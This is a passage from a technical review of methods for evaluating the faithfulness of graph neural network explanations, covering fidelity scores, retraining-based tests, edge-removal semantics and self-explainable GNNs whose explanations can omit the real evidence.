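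$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy}(t), \qquad \text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big)$$

A high GInX score means that the deleted edges were informative, and EdgeRank is higher for explainers that rank such edges first. If accuracy drops from 0.95 to 0.65 entirely within the first 10 per cent of edges deleted, EdgeRank is 0.30. If the same drop occurs as deletion goes from 80 to 90 per cent of edges, EdgeRank is $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$.

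The best part of the study is its use of three artificial explainers as controls. Truth gives high scores to the edges in the answer key, Inverse gives high scores to all the others, and Random assigns scores by chance. Deleting edges in Inverse's order should not lower accuracy until all the edges outside the key are gone. Amara and colleagues tested this on BA-HouseGrid, where each graph contains houses or grids. Without further training, the GNN's accuracy fell even in Inverse's order, so the drop came from the graphs being unlike those the GNN was trained on. With further training, deleting edges in Inverse's order did not lower accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply once 10 per cent of the edges had been deleted in Truth's order, and began to fall at 20 per cent in Random's. This is direct evidence that distribution shift distorts ordinary deletion tests and that retraining removes much of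 the distortion.

The comparison of synthetic and real graphs showed that Random did about as much damage as Truth on most of the other datasets with an answer key, partly because GNNs still perform well on what is left. On the mutagenicity data, a GNN classified 85 per cent of molecules correctly after half of their bonds were removed at random and it was trained further, down from 91 per cent.

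Evaluators must also choose carefully how many edges to delete. Many explainers give a nonzero score to only a few edges, and once these are gone the procedure deletes edges at random. Amara and colleagues therefore compare explainers at a level just above the size of the key, which is 10 per cent of edges for the mutagenicity data and 30 per cent for BA-2Motifs. BBBP has no key, so they had to pick a level and chose 30 per cent.

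One round of further training took between 24 and 291 seconds. For GIN on the digit graphs it took 225 seconds, so testing one explainer at ten deletion levels with five random seeds would take about three hours, and testing all twelve explainers in the study would take about a day and a half. Amara and colleagues therefore recommend GInX-Eval for validating answer keys and other scores, not for routine use.

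The more serious problem is that the GNN itself changes. Suppose a molecule contains two groups, A and B, either of which reveals the label, and the original GNN relies only on A. A faithful explainer marks A. After the evaluator deletes A from all the graphs, the GNN learns to use B, so accuracy stays high and the faithful explanation appears worthless. GInX-Eval is therefore better suited to judging an answer key than to judging an explainer.

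### Deleting a few edges at random

Zheng and colleagues avoid retraining by doing less damage. Their Robust Fidelity deletes a random part of the explanation, or of the rest of the graph, and averages over many draws. Let $S_\alpha(\cdot)$ pick each edge of a set with probability $\alpha$, and let $\bar{f}$ be the average output over the draws:

$$\text{Fidelity+}_{\alpha_1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i) - \bar{f}\big(G_i \setminus S_{\alpha_1}(E_i)\big)\Big)$$

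$$\text{Fidelity-}_{\alpha_2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i) - \bar{f}\big(E_i \cup S_{\alpha_2}(G_i \setminus E_i)\big)\Big)$$

Setting $\alpha_1$ to 1 and $\alpha_2$ to 0 gives the ordinary scores. Setting $\alpha_1$ to 0 and $\alpha_2$ to 1 deletes nothing, which avoids distribution shift but gives every explanation a score of 0. Zheng and colleagues use 0.1 and 0.9, which deletes about a tenth of the edges that the ordinary scores would delete, and take 50 draws per graph.

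To test the scores, they damaged answer keys by known amounts. They removed between 0 and 90 per cent of the key's edges, added between 0 and 90 per cent of the other edges, and checked whether each score got worse as the result moved further from the key. For Fidelity+ the ideal correlation with this distance is −1, and for Fidelity- it is 1:

| GNN and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity- | Robust Fidelity- |
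|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

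The ordinary scores are erratic, and on Tree-Cycles they slightly favor worse explanations. Tan and colleagues found perfect agreement with the answer key on the same type of graph, but they compared four explainers of widely varying quality, counted changed labels instead of using probabilities, and trained a different GNN. Their result evidently doesn't hold for smaller differences between explanations.

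Robust Fidelity is nearly perfect in seven rows and exactly backwards in the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN, which its inventors designed for graph classification, generalises poorly on this dataset. Yet it classified 97 per cent of the test nodes correctly, more than GCN did. GIN may instead solve the task without relying on the whole grid, just as GNNs in earlier studies did not rely on the whole house. The answer key would then be wrong for GIN, and the Robust Fidelity scores might be right.

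This uncertainty affects the whole validation, which treats agreement with the key as proof that a faithfulness score works because it assumes that an accurate GNN uses the key. In one MUTAG molecule, the GNN's probability for the class fell by 0.63 when it received only the key, but rose by 0.03 when it received only a deliberately wrong explanation. The wrong explanation therefore scored better on ordinary Fidelity-. The key scored better on Robust Fidelity-, with 0.30 against 0.35 (lower is better), and Zheng and colleagues count this as a success for the new score. But their GCN classified only 81 per cent of the test molecules correctly, and Chen and colleagues found signs that a GCN trained on these data relies on structures outside the key. The ordinary score may therefore have reflected what the GCN actually used.

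The small deletions also change what the scores measure. With a six-edge house and $\alpha_1$ at 0.1, the chance that a draw deletes no edge is $0.9^6$, or 53 per cent. With the two bonds of an NO₂ group, it is 81 per cent. Robust Fidelity- keeps 90 per cent of the graph outside the explanation, so it tests whether the prediction holds when a little of the rest is removed, rather than whether the explanation is enough by itself.

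The choice of $\alpha$ matters a good deal. On Tree-Cycles with GCN, the correlation for Fidelity+ had the wrong sign once $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2. Zheng and colleagues could see this because they had an answer key. An evaluator working on a payment network without one would have to assume that 0.1 is small enough. As with the ordinary scores, an explanation that covers the whole graph does well.

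The test uses the original GNN and doesn't need access to its weights. It took 4 to 17 times as long as ordinary fidelity, and at most about five minutes on the molecules.

### Training once on random deletions

Even small deletions disrupt some GNNs, and deleting a tenth of a very large explanation still removes many edges. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines partial deletion with further training, while avoiding a weakness of ROAR. In ROAR, the explainer chooses what to delete from the training data, so the pattern of deletions can reveal a graph's class. If the explainer always marks rings in one class and chains in the other, the retrained model can learn to tell the classes apart by what is missing. Accuracy then stays high, and the explainer gets a bad score even though it found the right parts.

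F-Fidelity instead copies the model and trains the copy on inputs from which it deletes random parts, up to a share $\beta$ of the whole. The explainer has no influence on these deletions, so one copy serves for all explainers. The evaluator then applies Robust Fidelity to the copy and limits every deletion to the amount that the copy saw in training. For an input with $n$ elements and an explanation of size $s$, the shares to delete are

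$$\alpha^+ = \min\Big(\alpha^+_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\Big), \qquad \alpha^- = \min\Big(\alpha^-_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{n - s}\Big)$$

Here $\alpha^-$ is the share of elements outside the explanation to delete, not the share to keep. For example, a graph might have 30 edges, 10 of them in the explanation, with $\beta = 0.1$ and both original shares set to one half. Without the limit, the test would delete five of the explanation's edges or ten of the others. The limit reduces both numbers to three.

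To get a known ranking without an answer key, Zheng and colleagues started from a reasonable explanation and added increasing amounts of noise. A good score should rank the noisier versions lower. This is a cleaner check than agreement with human annotations, although it assumes that the starting explanation is faithful. These are some of the rank correlations:

| Test | Ideal | Fidelity | ROAR | Robust Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
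|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, SmoothGrad explanations, deleting the top part | −1 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 images, Grad-CAM explanations, deleting the top part | −1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Boiler sensor data, keeping the top part | 1 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

On CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM, ROAR got the order almost exactly backwards, and F-Fidelity was the only score with the right sign. On two text datasets, ordinary fidelity did about as well as F-Fidelity because the language models stayed accurate when words were missing. Zheng and colleagues suggest first deleting random parts of the input, then using ordinary fidelity if the model's accuracy holds up.

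F-Fidelity's main experiments cover images, time series and text, so its usefulness on graphs has to be inferred. That inference is reasonable because Robust Fidelity was designed for graphs, but deleting an edge, unlike blacking out a pixel, also changes which nodes can exchange messages. Direct tests on molecules or citation networks are needed to show whether random deletions in training prepare a GNN for this change.

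F-Fidelity might also help with choosing the explanation size, which is otherwise arbitrary without an answer key. Suppose the input has $c_1$ equally important elements, the rest matter less, and the explainer ranks them all correctly. Zheng and colleagues prove that the expected Fidelity+ version of the score rises as the explanation grows to $c_1$ elements. Once the explanation is larger than both $c_1$ and $\beta n / \alpha^+_{\text{orig}}$, the score falls, because the number of deletions has reached its limit and more of them fall on unimportant elements. The turning point then indicates the size of the true explanation. On a real graph, this would work only if the explainer ranked the edges correctly, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

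Further training takes less compute here than in GInX-Eval, but it still replaces the original model with a copy. The copy learns from the true labels rather than the original model's predictions, and training with random gaps encourages it to use any redundant evidence. In the example of groups A and B, the copy may use both groups even if the original GNN relied on A alone. Deleting A would then have little effect on the copy, so a faithful explanation of the original would look weak. An evaluator could at least measure how often the two models agree on intact graphs. Frequent disagreement would make the copy unsuitable as a stand-in, though agreement would not prove that both models compute the label in the same way.

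### Random deletion as a yardstick

On some real graphs, deleting edges barely changes the accuracy of some models, so a deletion test has little to measure. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared twelve graph learning methods under various kinds of stress, using 25 datasets in all. In one test they deleted half the edges at random from three citation networks and a network of Wikipedia articles. The average accuracy of a graph attention network fell by only 1.5 percentage points, to 73.7 per cent. DeepWalk and Node2vec, which learn from the edges alone, lost nearly 10 points.

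The small average loss may hide changes at individual nodes that cancel out. Still, it suggests that the GNN's predictions depend heavily on the text attached to each node and that many edges are dispensable. If Fidelity+ is low on such a network, the explainer may have selected the wrong edges, or the GNN may depend so little on edges that its prediction would have stayed the same whichever ten were deleted.

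Guo and colleagues' benchmark also tests interpretation by measuring whether the parts of a graph that a method marks support the prediction better than random parts do. The same comparison would improve any of the deletion tests above, and it needs no answer key. If deleting an explanation lowers the GNN's confidence by 0.30 and deleting the same number of random edges lowers it by 0.25, most of the drop doesn't depend on which edges the explainer chose. The comparison also cancels some of the distribution shift, because both deletions damage the graph. Some shift remains because random edges are usually scattered across the graph, while explanations tend to be connected and leave one large hole.

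## Whether fidelity scores show how the model reasoned

Robust Fidelity, F-Fidelity and GInX-Eval are designed to keep the GNN's output reliable on altered graphs. Even if they succeeded completely, a fidelity score would only measure how that output responds to one kind of change in the graph. Evaluators usually want to know which parts of the graph the GNN relied on, and proofs and controlled experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that fidelity scores are often a poor guide to this. The same explanation can score very well or very badly depending on how the evaluator alters the graph, and even "removing an edge" can mean two different operations. Some GNNs predict perfectly while producing explanations unrelated to their reasoning, and most scores fail to detect this.

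### One form for all the scores

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, fit the existing scores into a common form. Let $f(G)$ be the GNN's output on graph $G$, let $G'$ be an altered copy of the graph, and let $d$ measure the difference between two outputs. Then

$$\text{Suf} = \underset{G' \sim p_{\text{keep}}}{\text{mean}}\ d\big(f(G), f(G')\big), \qquad \text{Nec} = \underset{G' \sim p_{\text{change}}}{\text{mean}}\ d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

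The alterations in $p_{\text{keep}}$ leave the explanation intact and change the rest of the graph, while those in $p_{\text{change}}$ do the opposite. If an explanation is sufficient, Suf is low, and if it is necessary, Nec is high. The familiar scores differ in the alterations they allow and in their choice of $d$:

| Score for sufficiency | Change outside the explanation | Measure of the effect |
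|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness (GraphXAI) | set features to zero | KL divergence over all classes |
| Fidelity- | remove all edges and features | probability of the predicted class |
| Robust Fidelity- | delete random edges | probability of the predicted class |
| Probability of sufficiency | multiply by the explainer's scores | whether the label changes |

Fidelity+, Robust Fidelity+ and the probability of necessity make the corresponding changes to the explanation itself.

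Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for many GNNs and graphs, the same explanation can get the best possible fidelity score with one set of alterations to the graph and the worst with another. The proof requires only one altered graph that still contains the explanation but gets a different prediction.

Suppose a GNN labels a node "red" or "blue" according to the majority of its neighbours. The node has three red neighbours and two blue ones, and an explainer marks the edge to one of the red neighbours. Fidelity- keeps only this edge, which leaves the node with one red neighbour and no blue ones. The GNN still predicts "red", so the explanation looks sufficient. Another test might delete the other two red neighbours but keep the blue ones. Blue neighbours then outnumber red ones by two to one, so the prediction changes and the explanation looks insufficient.

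The choice of $d$ can have a similar effect. Suppose that an alteration changes a GNN's probabilities for three classes from 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The probability of the predicted class stays the same, so Fidelity- shows no change, but the KL divergence, which compares all three probabilities, is infinite.

To see whether this matters in practice, Azzolin and colleagues compared three self-explainable GNNs on Motif2, an artificial dataset with planted motifs. One test replaced the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph and also deleted random edges, and the other only deleted random edges. The researchers ran both tests on graphs like those in the training data and on graphs with an unfamiliar type of base. The results are sufficiency scores in per cent, rescaled so that higher is better:

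| GNN | Familiar base, replacement | Familiar base, deletion | New base, replacement | New base, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

The top method differs between columns, but its lead is never more than three points and the standard deviations over five seeds range from one to nine, so noise could explain the changes at the top. CIGA's move from a distant last place on the familiar graphs to first or second on the new ones is harder to attribute to noise. On two other datasets, the type of alteration did not affect the ranking. The proof shows that scores can disagree completely, but these experiments give only modest evidence of how often the disagreement changes a ranking.

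### Irrelevant edges that cost nothing

Necessity scores have a more systematic fault in that they do not penalise an explanation for including edges the GNN ignores. Suppose a one-layer GNN runs on a chain of nodes, each passing messages to the one before it. The prediction for the first node can depend only on the edge from the second. An ideal explanation contains only that edge, while a bad one might contain the whole chain. Fidelity+ is calculated by removing the explanation from the graph. Removing either explanation cuts the first node off from its neighbour, so both get the same score.

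Robust Fidelity+ doesn't solve this problem. If it deletes each edge with 10 per cent probability, the chance of deleting the edge that matters is 10 per cent, no matter how many useless edges surround it.

Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation instead. If the test deletes one edge at random, it always deletes the relevant edge from an ideal explanation, which contains only that edge. If the explanation also contains nine irrelevant edges, the test deletes the relevant edge only one time in ten. The number deleted must not depend on the size of the graph being explained. Suppose an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and the test deletes a number equal to 10 per cent of the graph's edges. In a graph with 10 edges, the test deletes one edge, which is the relevant one half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, it deletes both. The researchers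 therefore base the number on the average graph size in the dataset.

Robust Fidelity+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21 per cent, when GSAT's explanations for Motif2 grew from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent. The score with a fixed number of deletions fell from 54 to 34 per cent, as it should if most of the additional edges were irrelevant.

*GraphFramEx* compares explanations of ten edges each, so an explainer cannot score higher just by marking more of the graph. But if only one edge matters, every explainer that includes it gets the same Fidelity+, whether the other nine edges are sensible or random.

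### When only the whole graph is perfectly faithful

Perfect faithfulness may not be a useful goal. Azzolin and colleagues consider injective GNNs, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Deleting any edge within such a GNN's reach changes the output at least slightly. A perfectly sufficient explanation of a node's label must therefore include everything within reach, and a perfectly sufficient explanation of a graph's label must include the whole graph. Both explanations can be written down without looking at the GNN's learned weights, so neither gives any information about what the GNN learned.

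The result does not apply if the test counts only changed labels, because a small change in probability usually leaves the label the same. An evaluator can also accept an explanation that is not perfectly faithful if it is much smaller. The evaluator then has to judge how much faithfulness to give up, because fidelity scores cannot determine this.

On some real data, a small explanation may not exist. Azzolin and colleagues found that LECI and GSAT gave nearly the same relevance score to every edge in film reviews turned into grammar trees and in LBAPcore, a large collection of molecules tested in chemical assays. LECI and GSAT were 83 and 79 per cent accurate on the reviews, and 71 and 70 per cent accurate on the molecules. An ordinary GIN, which did not have to select anything, reached 79.7 per cent on the reviews and 69.7 per cent on the molecules. A test based on each explainer's top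 ten edges would still produce a ranking on these data, even if the GNN uses the whole graph.

Self-explainable GNNs could in theory give small, perfectly faithful explanations if the selected subgraph stayed the same when the rest of the graph changed and nothing else influenced the prediction. Many popular designs fail the second condition because they give unselected edges a low weight instead of removing them, so the rest of the graph can still affect the prediction. Some versions of CIGA, and the scene-graph GNN that answers from a few selected objects, also pass on node vectors that already contain information from outside the explanation. Giving CIGA's classifier the original node features instead raised its faithfulness from 38 to 49 per cent on Motif2 and from 36 to 49 per cent on a dataset of coloured digits. But accuracy on the digits fell from 23 to 13 per cent, which is barely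 better than guessing.

### Two ways to remove an edge

Evaluators can remove the same edges and still run different tests. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes structural deletion from message suppression. Structural deletion takes an edge out of the graph, so the GNN recalculates everything that depends on the graph's structure, such as each node's number of neighbours. Message suppression leaves the edge in place but sets its message to zero.

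Their example is a layer that averages the messages reaching a node. If the node's three neighbours, $a$, $b$ and $c$, send the messages 6, 3 and 9, each message has a weight of 1/3 and the node receives 6. If the evaluator deletes the edges from $a$ and $b$, the weight of $c$ rises to 1 and the node receives 9. If the evaluator suppresses the two messages instead, the layer still counts three neighbours, so the weight of $c$ stays at 1/3 and the node receives 3.

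| | Message from $a$ | Message from $b$ | Weight of $c$ | Node receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact graph | 6 | 3 | 1/3 | 6 |
| Structural deletion | absent | absent | 1 | 9 |
| Message suppression | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 3 |

Structural deletion raises the total, while message suppression lowers it. If a higher total supports the predicted class, $a$ and $b$ look like evidence against the prediction under deletion and evidence for it under suppression.

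For a first layer that adds up weighted messages, the difference between the two results at node $v$ is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\ \text{remaining}} \big(c'_{uv} - c_{uv}\big)\,\psi_{uv}$$

where $\psi_{uv}$ is the message from $u$, $c_{uv}$ is its weight in the intact graph and $c'_{uv}$ is its weight after structural deletion. In the example, this is $(1 - 1/3) \times 9 = 6$. The removed edges do not appear in the formula. The whole difference comes from edges that the evaluator did not remove.

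Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations always give the same output if, in every layer, adding a message of zero doesn't change the result and a message's weight doesn't depend on which other edges exist. The node vectors are the same under both operations before the first layer, and these conditions keep them the same after each layer.

GIN meets both conditions because it adds up messages with a weight of 1. GCN fails the second because it weights each message by the number of neighbours at both ends of the edge. GATv2, a GNN with attention, also fails the second because the attention weights at a node must sum to 1, so removing one neighbour increases the others' weights. A layer that takes a plain average fails the first because a message of zero still counts towards the number of messages it divides by.

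The researchers checked this on untrained GNNs by trying every possible set of removed edges in a small graph. The largest difference in the raw output was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. For GraphSAGE, it was 0 when messages were summed and 0.410 when they were averaged. Because the weights were random, these results show only that the operations may disagree. Testing whether this affects evaluations of trained GNNs would require another experiment.

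### Matching the explainer to the test

Many explainers also alter the graph, so their designers face the same choice as the evaluator. Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of Integrated Gradients for edges. Both gradually turn each edge on and add up the gradients along the way. The structural version scales an edge before the GNN calculates the message weights, and the message version scales the message afterwards. The two can rank the same graph's edges differently.

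The team then tested each ranking with both kinds of removal. It removed the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of edges and recorded how far the raw score of the originally predicted class fell. The area under this curve, $F$, is the ranking's deletion score. In the subscripts below, the first letter gives the ranking and the second gives the test, with S for structural and M for message:

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

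$C_S$ is the structural ranking's lead over the message ranking under structural deletion, and $C_M$ is the message ranking's lead over the structural ranking under message suppression. If both are positive, each ranking does better on the test that matches it. If $D$ is positive, the structural ranking does better relative to the message ranking under structural deletion than under message suppression, even if it does worse than the message ranking on both tests.

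The experiment covered nine graph classification datasets, five of them real, and three architectures: GIN, GCN and GATv2. For each combination of dataset and architecture, the team trained 40 GNNs, with ten random seeds at each of four depths from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per GNN. GIN served as a control on all nine datasets. There the two kinds of removal differed by less than 0.00001, so errors in the software are an unlikely cause of the differences elsewhere. The team excluded the GNNs trained on Tox21, a set of real molecules, because they predicted nearly the same class for every molecule. That left 11 combinations:

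| Dataset | GNN | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (real) | GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.738 |
| Mutagenicity (real) | GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| BACE (real) | GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| Reddit-Binary (real) | GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 1.253 |
| MUTAG (real) | GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.297 |
| Mutagenicity (real) | GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| BACE (real) | GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
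| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| SPMotif | GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.497 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

The relative score of the two rankings depended on the type of removal in 10 of the 11 combinations, and the direction was the same for every seed in those ten. In nine, each ranking did better than the other on its own test. Both exceptions were on artificial datasets, so this pattern held on all four real datasets that remained in the analysis, three of which are sets of molecules. On Synth-Dist, where the label depends on the distance between two houses, the message ranking did better on both tests. On BA-2Motifs, the result varied with depth, from 0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

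Two other choices affected the results. When the team measured the probability of the predicted class instead of its raw score, $D$ became clearly positive on BA-2Motifs and was no longer clearly positive on SPMotif. The main test also treated the two directions of an edge separately, so it could block the message from one atom to another but leave the message in the opposite direction. When the team removed both directions together, each ranking did best on its own test in all 11 combinations.

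The evidence from GNNExplainer is weaker. In its PyTorch Geometric version, the mask scales messages after the GNN has calculated their weights. Di Mauro and colleagues kept each of the resulting rankings fixed and tested it under both message suppression and structural deletion. The scores differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations, with five rankings scoring higher under message suppression and two under structural deletion. The team also built a structural version of GNNExplainer, but each version outscored the other on its own test in only four combinations. Repeated runs on the same graph often gave very different rankings, and training for up to 1,600 rounds didn't reliably stabilize them, so the researchers treat this part as exploratory.

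Di Mauro and colleagues also list limits to their main result. Ten seeds give only approximate confidence intervals, and the datasets are standard benchmarks, not a random sample of uses. All three combinations with GATv2 involve molecules, so the effect of attention cannot be separated from the effect of the data. They chose the raw score as their main measure after discarding an earlier run but before seeing the final results. Neither operation avoids distribution shift, since structural deletion can produce impossible molecules and message suppression can produce internal calculations that never occurred in training. They do not claim that either operation is correct in general, or that a larger deletion score means a better explanation.

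### Perfect predictions with unrelated explanations

In the red-and-blue example, the marked edge was at least part of the evidence. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that a self-explainable GNN can give an explanation that contains none of the evidence. Each graph in the paper's simplest dataset has up to 100 red and blue nodes in total, plus one green node and one violet node. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. The green and violet nodes appear in every graph, so they carry no information about the label.

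The module that selects the explanation could count the colours, then select the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The module that predicts the label would only have to learn that violet means "positive" and green means "negative". The selection module would then be solving the task itself and encoding the answer in its choice of node. The predictions would always be right, but the explanation would always be a node that has nothing to do with the task.

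Training can favour this arrangement. One common type of self-explainable GNN minimises a quantity that, once every node is either fully selected or fully rejected, comes to

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of selected nodes}}{\text{number of nodes}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on size. In a graph of 100 nodes, selecting the violet node costs $0.01\lambda$, while selecting all the red and blue nodes costs $0.98\lambda$. The error is zero in both cases, so the uninformative explanation is better by this measure. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such explanations can reach the optimum for five published designs. The proof does not imply that training will always find them.

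Less extreme explanations can also hide most of the reasoning. According to *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025), the same kind of training favours the smallest subgraph that would get the same label by itself. This works well for a task such as finding a house, because the house remains sufficient whatever surrounds it. It works less well for telling apart a classifier that checks whether a graph has any edge and one that checks whether every node has an edge. Both output "yes" for a triangle, and a single edge is a smallest sufficient subgraph for both, so the explanation does not distinguish two quite different rules. The edge is also unnecessary for the first classifier, since the triangle still has two edges without it.

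The green node can get excellent fidelity scores even though the GNN reaches its answer by counting the red and blue nodes. In a graph with more red nodes than blue, the explanation is the green node. If the evaluator keeps only that node, the red and blue counts are tied at zero. The selection module treats a tie as "negative" and selects green again, so the prediction stays the same and Fidelity- is perfect. If the evaluator removes the green node, the prediction module does not receive the code it needs and gives each class a probability of 0.5. Fidelity+ therefore suggests that the node was necessary, but it was necessary only for passing on the answer.

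Other scores fail for different reasons. Robust Fidelity- deletes only edges, which doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes. A test that replaces everything outside the explanation with the same part of another graph from the same class also leaves the majority colour unchanged.

### The extension sufficiency test

Azzolin and colleagues' proposed remedy, the extension sufficiency test (EST), considers every graph between the explanation and the full graph. If $E$ is the explanation,

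$$\text{EST}(E, G) = \max_{E\,\subseteq\,G'\,\subseteq\,G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

A low EST value means that no combination of deletions outside the explanation changes the output much. Because EST takes the maximum rather than the average, an explanation fails if even one combination changes the output a lot. For example, if a graph has 12 blue nodes and 10 red ones and the explanation is the violet node, deleting two blue nodes produces a tie and changes the prediction.

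Trying every graph would take too long, so the test keeps the explanation, randomly drops about half of the other nodes, then drops about half of the remaining edges outside the explanation. The main experiments repeated this 50 times per explanation.

A developer can also plant unrelated explanations deliberately, and Azzolin and colleagues used GNNs with such explanations as a benchmark because a good test should reject them. The table gives the percentage that each test rejected, as a range over three self-explainable GNNs. The digits are images turned into graphs, and each film review contains one added comma and one added full stop:

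| Test | Coloured nodes | Digits | Mutagenic molecules | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity- | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fidelity+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Robust Fidelity- | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Replacing the rest of the graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

EST was the most consistent test, but it still missed about half of the bad explanations on two datasets. With 1,000 attempts per explanation instead of 50, it rejected about 65 per cent of the bad explanations on the coloured nodes for one GNN, while the other tests hardly improved. Its misses probably include graphs where one colour has a large majority. If there are 80 blue nodes and 10 red ones, dropping a random half will almost never reverse the majority. EST's definition includes deletions that would reverse it, but the random search is unlikely to find them.

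A test that rejected every explanation would catch all the bad ones, so Azzolin and colleagues also trained GNNs to give explanations that contained all the relevant information, which a test of sufficiency should accept. EST wrongly rejected 1 per cent of these on the coloured nodes and between 1 and 7 per cent on the digits. The test that replaces the rest of the graph wrongly rejected 35 to 93 per cent, so its high rejection rates in the table are weak evidence that it can tell bad explanations from good ones.

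The researchers could run this control only on tasks where they knew all the relevant information. They couldn't run an equivalent on the mutagenic molecules, where deleting half of the atoms outside an explanation rarely leaves a chemically possible molecule. EST rejected 94 to 97 per cent of the explanations for these molecules, and some of those rejections may have been due to distribution shift. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather reject some faithful explanations than approve unfaithful ones. But the unknown rate of false rejections is a serious drawback for ranking explainers on real graphs.

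Unrelated explanations also arose without anyone planting them. The team trained the same three designs in the ordinary way, with settings that encouraged small explanations, and inspected what they highlighted:

| Data and GNN | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Rejected by Fidelity- (%) | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes, SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | green or violet node |
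| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | background |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | the digit |
| Molecules, GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | single atoms |
| Reviews, DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | punctuation and common words |
| Reviews, SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | emotional words |
| Reviews, GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | the whole review |

One GSAT model trained on the coloured nodes gave explanations that look much more reasonable, usually selecting a single red node for negative graphs and a single blue node for positive ones. Fidelity- rejected only 0.9 per cent of these explanations and Robust Fidelity- rejected none, while EST rejected 58.7 per cent. The colour is relevant, but one node cannot show that the GNN compared the numbers of red and blue nodes in the whole graph.

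The last row of the table shows the main gap in EST. An explanation that consists of the whole review always passes, because there is nothing outside it to delete. EST can therefore detect missing evidence but not unnecessary additions. Azzolin and colleagues left out a necessity score because it would not help expose codes like the green node.

### Published rankings on real graphs

Post-hoc explainers cannot produce such a code in the same way, because the GNN makes its prediction before the explainer runs. The example of the green and violet nodes therefore applies mainly to self-explainable GNNs, whose accuracy is little evidence of the quality of their explanations. The blind spots in the scores affect both groups. For example, a test that only deletes edges cannot detect reliance on a node's own features, which may be most of the evidence in a citation network.

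The type of removal matters for comparisons that use GCN, including *GraphFramEx*. An explainer such as Occlusion, which deletes edges from the graph, has an advantage if the evaluator also deletes edges. GNNExplainer, which usually masks messages instead, may be at a disadvantage. In experiments by Di Mauro and colleagues, the structural version of GNNExplainer beat the usual one under structural deletion in all seven combinations with real data, although the margins were often small and the rankings unstable. Part of GNNExplainer's poor record on real graphs could therefore come from a mismatch between its implementation and the test. Nobody has repeated a comparison like *GraphFramEx* with both kinds of removal, so the effect on each explainer's ranking is unknown.

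Rankings based only on whether an explanation preserves the prediction, such as the scene-graph results for ReFine and RC-Explainer, show only which method finds small subgraphs that the GNN classifies the same way as the full graph. An explanation consisting of one edge to a red neighbour would pass that test even though the GNN had counted all five neighbours.

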